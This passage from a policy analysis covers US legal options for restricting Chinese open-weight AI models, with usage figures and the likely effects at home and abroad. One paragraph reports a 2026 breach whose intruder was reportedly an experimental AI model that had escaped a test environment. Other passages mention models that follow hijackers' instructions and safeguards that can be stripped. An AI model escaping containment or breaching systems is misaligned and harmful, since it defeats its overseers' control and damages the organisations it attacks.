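Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify that they comply. A contractor that knowingly makes a false certification can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. An engineer who knows that a product was built from DeepSeek weights would then have a financial reason to report it, and inspectors have few better ways than such reports to trace a renamed model.

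Congress has a much stronger precedent in section 889 of the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act. It bars federal agencies from buying telecom and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Agencies also may not contract with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if the system has nothing to do with the company's government work. A similar rule for AI could make Airbnb choose between Qwen and its federal customers. Amazon sells so much to the government that it might drop Chinese models from its cloud.

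Section 889 exempts equipment that cannot redirect users' data or permit visibility into it. If an AI rule included the same exemption and applied it to what the developer can see, an offline copy of Qwen might qualify. A federal judge in Texas rejected Huawei's challenge to section 889 in 2020, reasoning that Congress may decide how to spend federal money and that nobody has a right to government contracts.

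A rule that reached contractors' private use would still be easier to challenge than the DHS order. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups receiving AIDS funding to declare their opposition to prostitution, because the condition controlled their speech outside the programme. A university that studies Qwen's weights with private money could use that argument, though it would help Airbnb much less.

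States have the same freedom when they act as buyers. In 2023 a federal judge upheld Texas's ban on TikTok on state devices and networks, although professors complained that it stopped them from studying the app. Two weeks earlier, another federal judge had blocked Montana's statewide ban on TikTok, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment and intruded on federal power over foreign affairs. A state should therefore be able to bar Kimi K3 from its own offices, but it probably could not bar its residents from using the model.

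### What an Entity List designation would do

The Entity List restricts only exports to a listed company, and Commerce usually refuses the licences that suppliers need.

If Commerce listed Moonshot, Amazon could still host K3 and pay Moonshot 30 percent of the revenue, because money is not an item under the export rules. Amazon would need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished code that makes K3 run faster on Amazon's chips. The rules don't cover code that engineers publish for everyone, so open collaboration could continue. A bank or cloud company might still avoid Moonshot, because few compliance departments want to risk breaking the rules. Stan calls a listing a "soft blacklist" for this reason.

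A listing has little effect on open weights, as Z.ai shows. Commerce listed the company in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernize China's military, and Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing may have slowed Z.ai by making it harder to buy hardware, but unlisted Chinese labs face most of the same chip controls, so the effect is difficult to isolate. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints, but weights are no longer a chokepoint once they are published.

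The administration held back DeepSeek's listing for diplomatic reasons, and Commerce would face little legal risk if it listed the company now. A senior State Department official has accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, according to Stan. Commerce needs only specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe a company threatens US security or foreign policy, and Congress exempted these decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that Commerce could not list it over alleged forced labour, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing.

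### Treasury sanctions

Blocking sanctions are much broader. They freeze a company's property in the United States and bar Americans from providing anything to the company or receiving anything from it. If the Treasury imposed them on Moonshot, Amazon could not pay for K3, Apple could not carry the Kimi app, and Hugging Face would probably have to close Moonshot's account.

The Treasury may not need a new emergency declaration, because Executive Order 13694 of 2015 already lets it sanction those responsible for significant thefts of trade secrets by computer. Officials would have to show that distillation through false accounts is such a theft, and Moonshot would dispute that.

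Copies already on American servers are harder to restrict. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that disguises where money came from, because North Korean hackers had used it. Some of the service's programs ran automatically, and nobody could change or remove them. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that these programs were not property under IEEPA because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury dropped the sanctions the next year.

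A company running DeepSeek's R1 could make much the same argument about its copy, since DeepSeek cannot withdraw the model or stop anyone from using it. The comparison is weaker for K3, whose licence reserves rights to Moonshot. Even before it lost the Tornado Cash case, the Treasury had advised that Americans could copy the service's open-source code and publish it for others to read. Sanctions would therefore mainly hurt Moonshot's American business. The informational-materials exemption would also give owners of downloaded copies a defence.

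### Equipment lists, trade cases and liability

The FCC's Covered List, which includes Hikvision's cameras, names communications equipment and services that Congress or certain security agencies have judged an unacceptable risk. New equipment on the list cannot get the approval that radio devices need before sale. The FCC added foreign-made drones and their main components in December 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that the restriction covers new models and complained that DJI's drones had already spread through American industry.

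The FCC's Covered List can include software, and Kaspersky's has been on it since 2022. But a weights file needs no radio approval, so listing Qwen would hardly affect a company that downloads it. A listing would matter more for a drone or robot with Qwen built in. The FCC would have to define those devices more carefully than it defined "critical infrastructure" in the rules challenged in the Hikvision case.

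Just Security proposes that companies take complaints about distillation to the International Trade Commission. A federal appeals court held in *TianRui v. International Trade Commission* (2011) that the commission can act on stolen trade secrets even when the theft took place abroad. The commission probably cannot block downloads, but it could bar imports of a Chinese robot with K3 on its internal drive.

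Anthropic would have to identify the secret that Moonshot took. It sells Claude's answers to anyone who pays, so those answers are hard to call secret, though hidden reasoning or a systematic map of the model's abilities might qualify. Anthropic would also have to show harm to an American industry. A civil suit under the Defend Trade Secrets Act avoids the problem with downloads. That law permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so the false accounts would be central to the case. Even if Anthropic won damages from Moonshot, an Ohio retailer would not have to delete K3 as a result.

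Officials also considered making American hosts liable for security breaches involving Chinese models. A president could put such a term in federal contracts, but an executive order cannot by itself give injured customers a new right to sue a cloud company; Congress or a state legislature would have to create it. Ordinary negligence law already lets some victims sue a company that deployed a model carelessly, regardless of who trained it.

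Hugging Face would have additional defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over what their users post, although courts have not settled whether it covers model weights. The First Amendment may also require proof that the host knew of the danger. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for obscene books even if they did not know the contents, because sellers would stop stocking books they had not read. Hugging Face could not inspect every uploaded model for hidden behaviour, so automatic liability would push it to remove thousands of harmless ones. A duty to act on a specific official finding would be much less vulnerable to legal challenge.

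### Warnings and informal pressure

Officials may not need a legal restriction if they can frighten companies into avoiding Chinese models. In July they considered warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. A bank would take a letter from its regulator seriously even without an order, because the regulator inspects its books and can penalize it for poor risk management. Abandoning a Chinese model such as Qwen might take the bank a few months' work, but a dispute with its regulator could do it much more harm.

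Congress has already used this kind of pressure. When the chairmen announced the investigation in April, they said that Airbnb and Anysphere's use of Chinese models threatened "critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Anysphere has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing the models out, although no court reviewed the accusation and the committees had no power to order the change.

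The government may generally say what it thinks, including that a model is dangerous. The NSA's September advisory on distillation is lawful on that basis. Because the advisory binds nobody, Moonshot would struggle to get a court to review it. The law is different when officials threaten to use their power to suppress someone's speech.

The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). In 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their links with the NRA, the gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. A regulator may criticize a group and enforce the law against insurers, but may not use that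 enforcement power to make insurers punish the group for its advocacy.

Courts decide whether an official's warning is coercive by considering its words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood it as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. A letter advising banks to test Chinese models for hijacking before connecting them to payment systems would clearly not be coercive. A letter hinting that banks using Qwen would face closer inspections of their mortgage lending would be much like what Vullo was accused of doing.

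*Vullo* is of little use to a bank that uses Qwen to sort invoices, because the bank would have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech. Hugging Face would have a better case if a regulator pressed its bank to drop it for hosting Chinese models and the discussion around them. Even a plaintiff with a good case may not win damages. Vullo herself later won immunity because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Members of Congress are even harder to challenge. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court found that Senator Elizabeth Warren had not coerced Amazon by urging it to change how it promoted a book on Covid-19, partly because a single senator had no power to punish the company.

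### The House report's recommendations

The two chairmen's report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations under five headings. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees had asked whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones. Smalley reports that the first heading, "Build the American Alternative", includes an American open-weight AI initiative. Congress can fund such an initiative with almost no legal risk. The initiative would also address DoorDash's stated reason for using Chinese models, which a ban would not.

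The committees also want a standard for documenting where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The government can require both from its suppliers. A requirement for all companies would probably also survive a legal challenge, since "based on Qwen" is a plain factual disclosure. Companies might object that a detailed list reveals trade secrets, so a confidential filing would be easier to defend than a public one. Systematic testing of Chinese models is already lawful, as CAISI's work shows, and would provide the evidence needed for later restrictions.

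The proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work has the most support in existing law. The Select Committee suggested much the same in April 2025, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. If Congress confines the rule to the contract itself, as in section 1532, it should survive a legal challenge. Extending it to everything a contractor does, as in section 889, would raise the argument about conditions on speech and would amount to a ban for many large companies.

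The recommendation on "sensitive critical infrastructure functions" carries more risk because it restricts private companies that may sell nothing to the government. It would still be much safer than a general ban, because officials could rely on the evidence about hijacking and insecure code without having to show that ordinary uses such as parcel tracking are dangerous.

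## Effects on open models in the United States and abroad

A general ban on Chinese models would affect many users with no connection to critical infrastructure, including start-ups that choose a cheap coding model and foreign governments that download weights from American websites. How much it would harm them depends on how widely they use the models and what they could use instead.

### How widely people use Chinese models

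The House chairmen's claim that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads probably comes from Hugging Face (2026), which gave the same number in its spring report. Hugging Face also attributed about half of all downloads to individuals and groups with no clear home country. The 41 percent probably covers a narrower set of models or a different period, since the two shares together would leave less than a tenth of downloads for the United States and everyone else.

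Other counts depend just as much on the method. The Decoder reported that Stanford researchers looked at every download on Hugging Face and found China barely ahead of the United States. "Economies of Open Intelligence" looked only at popular new models and found a wide Chinese lead, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models, excluding image generators and other specialized systems. It also counts new derived models on Hugging Face, but the count relies on uploaders to name the base model, so it misses derivatives whose uploaders hide it. To measure actual use, the report uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models.

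| What the figure counts | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Hugging Face downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face downloads of popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| New derived models, by origin of the base model | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
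| Tokens on OpenRouter, leading open models only | January 2026 | 72.7% | Not given |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, all models | Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | At least 9% |

The last row comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), which put the week's total at 210 trillion tokens. The national totals seem to cover only the nine busiest models, so about 80 trillion tokens are not attributed to any country. A year earlier, OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one Chinese model was among the top nine.

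None of these numbers measures the American market. A cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while automated test software may download a small model thousands of times. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads and those above 100 billion for 1 percent, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report. Kimi K3, the model that started the dispute, therefore hardly shows up in download figures. OpenRouter's data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run their own copies of models.

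Spending data shows a much smaller role for open models. The expense-management company Ramp found that 6.1 percent of its AI-buying customers paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. Ramp's data excludes free downloads, so it would miss much of Airbnb's use of open models. Chinese models lead among open models, but open models remain a minor part of what American businesses pay for.

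The three companies in the House investigation had different reasons for choosing Chinese models. Airbnb wanted cheap models that it could adapt to customer support. DoorDash's founder described giving lower-level AI work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The company's research lab had found that K2.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it used before, according to Quartz (2026), so DoorDash upgraded to both. Cursor's maker needed weights that it could retrain extensively, which the leading closed labs do not publish.

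### What could replace them

Companies that need a small model can choose from many American ones, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite. Llama and Gemma were each still the base for about a tenth of new derived models through early 2026, even though Meta and Google released little in that time. OpenAI and Nvidia have done well with mid-sized models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of similar size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

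There are far fewer American alternatives among the largest models. In every month from January to July 2026, the largest new Chinese open model had at least 754 billion parameters, while in five of those months the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, with 952 billion, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

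Most American open models above 100 billion parameters in those months were versions of Chinese ones. This may overstate American dependence, because the count includes copies that American companies had only compressed, converted to another file format or adapted to their chips. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many of these. A ban that covered derived models would also remove these copies and the American engineering that went into them.

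Most comparisons of price and performance are between open and closed models. In the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60 percent as much. Mozilla estimated that open models lag by a little over four months. Hugging Face estimated the lag at two to five months in its autumn report and said that open models cost about a tenth as much in some uses, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Its example is a web-design test in which GLM-5.2, at $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, at $50.

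A ban on Chinese models would leave American and European open models available, so its effect on users depends on how those compare with the Chinese ones. Users would mainly lose quality. The House committees cited a ranking that put the best American open-weight model in tenth place. Price should be less of a problem. Any host can serve an open model, so its price depends mostly on how much computing it needs, and an American model of the same size and design would cost about as much to run.

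It is hard to tell from adoption figures how much quality users would lose if a popular model were restricted. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in use, because people choosing among free models tend to take the best one. If the second-best model is nearly as good, users would lose little by switching to it.

Europe offers fewer replacements. The French company Mistral led the field in 2023, but the European share of new derived models fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent in February 2026. A Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of a national model, which is more than any major Chinese lab publishes. The release is valuable to researchers who want to reproduce the training, but the model is less capable than K3.

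### Start-ups, researchers and defenders

At the prices in Hugging Face's example, a start-up whose product generates 2 billion output tokens a month would pay $8,800 a month for GLM-5.2 or $100,000 for Fable 5, ignoring input charges. If GLM-5.2 were restricted, most start-ups would look for something priced in between, such as an American open model or a cheaper closed one. But a company whose product depends on the low price might not find a good enough replacement, while its competitors abroad could keep using GLM-5.2.

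Switching also takes time, which DoorDash estimated at six months. A start-up may have only one model, built into everything it sells, and enough money for a year. Executives including Flo Crivello, who runs the AI start-up Lindy, have publicly praised Chinese models for cutting costs, according to a report excerpted on Slashdot.

If Qwen were restricted, researchers would lose a shared base model, which they need to check one another's results. People have built more than 170,000 derived models on Qwen. A research exemption would solve this in principle, but universities get their models through Hugging Face and cloud providers, which might find it simpler to drop Qwen than to check which customers are researchers.

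The clearest example of how restrictions could weaken security is the 2026 breach that Hugging Face analysed with GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused to help. By preliminary accounts, the intruder was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment. GLM-5.2 did not refuse, and running it locally let Hugging Face examine the evidence without sending details of its weaknesses to an outside provider.

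This episode strongly supports letting defenders have capable models without heavy restrictions, but it is weaker support for Chinese models in particular. An American open-weight model might also have answered, and American labs could give vetted security teams versions of their closed models that refuse less. The House committees asked whether cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones. Until one of the American alternatives is reliably available during an emergency, a ban would remove a tool that worked.

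### Repositories, clouds and American developers

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models and has users worldwide. If a US order made it delete Chinese weights, a developer in Kenya could no longer download them from the site. Congress or the Commerce Department could instead forbid only downloads from within the United States, as the TikTok law did for app stores. Hugging Face would then have to block those downloads, though users could get around the block with a VPN.

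Deleting Chinese models from Hugging Face worldwide would help its Chinese alternatives more than it would help American security. Lambert and Brand mention that developers already download models from ModelScope, Alibaba's repository. If Chinese weights were available only there, American officials could no longer ask an American company who was downloading them, and some users would start getting American models from ModelScope too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could similarly lose foreign customers to Alibaba Cloud if the rule barred them from serving Chinese models abroad.

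Companies made these objections in two letters that July, which helps explain why reported numbers of signatories differ. On 22 July the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed one on behalf of small firms, according to the Atlantic Council. The signatories cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network in which nearly half used open-weight models in their products. The survey counted open-weight models from every country, so the share relying on Chinese ones is probably lower. The letter warned that a ban would "function as a tax on intelligence" that foreign rivals would not face.

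Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies argued in their letter, published two days later, that open weights prevent AI's gains from ending up in a few hands. By September, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations had signed, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Just Security counts 179 signatories, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon. That total matches the start-ups' letter, but the four later signatories seem more likely to have signed the large companies' letter.

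Many of these companies stand to profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs them, and Microsoft rents out the servers. Support from OpenAI and Google is more surprising, because their closed models compete with cheap Chinese ones. If they did sign, that is evidence against David Sacks's claim that the leading closed labs wanted the government to remove their open-source competition, at least for those two.

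A ban would send customers to American developers of open models, but they worry about the precedent because most of the arguments against K3 would apply to their own models. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Nemotron, and Nvidia could not recall it. A government that had banned one country's weights for those reasons would find it easier to ban others, and the June order against Anthropic's models showed that the US government was willing to act against an American company at short notice. A lab deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it intends to give away would have to consider that risk.

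### Other governments

Several governments restricted DeepSeek before the United States did. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government systems, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. These measures mostly dealt with personal data and official devices, and none of the four governments barred private companies from running the model weights.

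Many poorer countries see more danger in depending on American companies, and recent US policy gives them reason to. The US government capped much of the world's access to advanced chips in January 2025, then dropped the rule that May. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models also cut off customers abroad, but nobody could have cut off a copy of Qwen on a server in Kuala Lumpur. Sharma quotes Malaysian descriptions of Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control".

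Sharma doubts that this control goes very far. In 2025 Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI, which was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. The weights are free, but a country that adopts them may also end up buying Chinese chips, cloud services and training.

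Some governments hedge between American and Chinese models. The main regional models in Southeast Asia are deliberately built on both. A US ban would not bind these countries, but it could make this approach harder to maintain if American clouds and repositories had to stop handling Chinese models everywhere. Developers there would then have to choose, and Sharma expects many to take whichever models cost least and offer the most control.

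She argues that the United States should compete by offering good open models along with affordable computing and financing, and that almost no one except Nvidia, which wants to sell chips, is doing so. The two House chairmen partly agree. They called for a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt, IANS reported, and they want to work with allies on common rules. But allies may prefer rules that depend less on nationality. The European Commission's new cybersecurity plan, for example, combines stronger testing with the use of open-source models where appropriate.

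### China's response

Chinese officials and state media have portrayed the American measures as protectionism. After the House committees wrote to DoorDash, experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the request politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. China already screens every AI model offered to its public, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell there, so it has little room to retaliate in kind and any retaliation would more likely hit other trade.

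China may also limit its own exports. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would control the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempt technology already public through open-source releases, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licences. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

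The draft would not cover existing copies of Qwen and K3, or foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API. This is almost the reverse of what American officials should want. The hosted service, which sends Americans' prompts to Chinese servers, would stay freely available, while a lab that wanted to publish its next set of weights might need a licence.

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. Some observers took Xi Jinping's call in a July speech for countries to "encourage open source" as a promise to keep publishing weights. Webster points out that Xi went on to call for security and controllability, both of which Chinese regulation has long demanded. The October draft, which came two months after Webster wrote, is consistent with his argument because it makes open releases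 easier than other exports but does not completely exempt future ones.

An American ban could lead China to release fewer open models or more. Chinese labs publish weights partly to win users abroad, and losing the American market would weaken that reason. Moonshot would also lose the revenue it hopes to collect from American cloud providers. But Chinese officials might see a ban as a chance for China to become the main supplier of open models to the rest of the world, and would then want more releases.

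### The Huawei comparison

The House chairmen's best argument is about timing. Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment cost far more than Congress first expected. Congress set aside $1.9 billion, then added another $3 billion when approved costs reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished. Each small carrier had made a reasonable choice in buying affordable equipment that worked, and none had reason to consider what would happen if hundreds of others did the same.

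The same could be true of AI models. Airbnb saves money by using Qwen, but it doesn't bear the consequences of any national dependence that results. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" for a lower price. If he is right, waiting for them to act voluntarily will not work, and every year of delay makes the eventual replacement more expensive. The chairmen add that the period of low prices may already be ending, because K3's licence requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot.

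The comparison with Huawei fails for the weights themselves, which need no supplier once downloaded. Sharma accepts this but thinks Washington has misunderstood what went wrong with Huawei. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state used a Huawei backdoor for espionage. Huawei's power came from customers having to return to it as their supplier, and Chinese labs could gain the same power through future releases and the chips and cloud services around them. When DeepSeek released its latest major model in the spring, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.

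For now, the evidence on switching favours the critics of a ban. Developers moved from Mistral's models to Meta's Llama and then to Qwen in less than three years, which suggests they can change suppliers. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. But Qwen's lead has lasted longer than Mistral's did, and each new tool or derived model built around Qwen makes switching a little harder. The chairmen's case would be much stronger if companies stayed with Qwen after a clearly better American open model appeared.

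### Alternatives to a ban

Anthropic, which did not sign the industry letter, comes closest among the big labs to supporting action against Chinese models, but it opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models". It wants policies to prevent the distillation of American models by companies in an authoritarian state that is trying to overtake the United States. It also wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It argues against distillation partly on the grounds that it weakens the incentive to do research, because a lab that spends billions will struggle to recover the money if a competitor can collect the results through false accounts and give them away.

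Just Security suspects that this position would in effect ban Chinese models, because officials would approve open models from Mistral, Nvidia and Google and exclude Chinese ones over unproven accusations. Whether this happens depends on the standard of proof. If the government had to prove in court that a particular lab had used false accounts, it could punish Moonshot without affecting users of Alibaba's Qwen models, unless it proved a similar case against Alibaba. If an accusation were enough, the result would be close to the ban Just Security fears.

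The Atlantic Council proposes regulating "conduct, not code". The government would enforce laws against credential fraud and trade-secret theft, restrict sales of advanced chips, and decline to buy models it distrusts. Private companies could keep running public weights. The lawyer who wrote it also works for a venture capital firm with AI investments, but the proposal's main argument does not depend on his authority. A few companies do the distillation, and the government can pursue them without involving businesses that merely use the models. However, the fraud and trade-secret laws are hard to enforce against people in China, and they do not address a dangerous model that a lab developed without fraud or theft.

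In June, CNAS described how Chinese companies had released a series of open-weight models with permissive licences and API prices far below American ones. The title of its *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests a graduated approach in which restriction is one of several tools. Such an approach could limit a model to low-risk uses, without banning it, if the model follows hijackers' instructions.

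A proposal in Just Security would test every capable model, whatever its origin, for cyber risks, biological risks and loss of human control. Models that passed could enter the American market, and regulators could withdraw them if later tests found a problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that an industry body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers run the tests. A bill called the Great American AI Act would instead have CAISI oversee a network of approved auditors. China would have little basis to object to screening, since it also requires tests of foreign models, though for political content.

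Testing models regardless of origin addresses the charge of protectionism and would catch an American model with the same faults, but it would be awkward to apply to open weights. A regulator that found a flaw in K3 after release could order Amazon to stop selling it but could not recall the copies already downloaded, so testing before release would matter much more than testing afterwards. Moonshot might refuse to submit its models. CAISI could still test the published weights, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then anyone could have downloaded them.

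Regulators would also have to decide how to treat the 170,000 models derived from Qwen. Testing each one is impossible, and exempting them all would let someone remove a model's safeguards and call the result a new version. Regulators could require tests only above a capability threshold, which would exempt a small parcel-tracking chatbot but cover a retrained K3.

A neutral test might still exclude mostly Chinese models at first, because no American lab has released an open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. But if regulators barred every open-weight model with that ability, they would probably also bar the next American one good enough to replace GLM-5.3.
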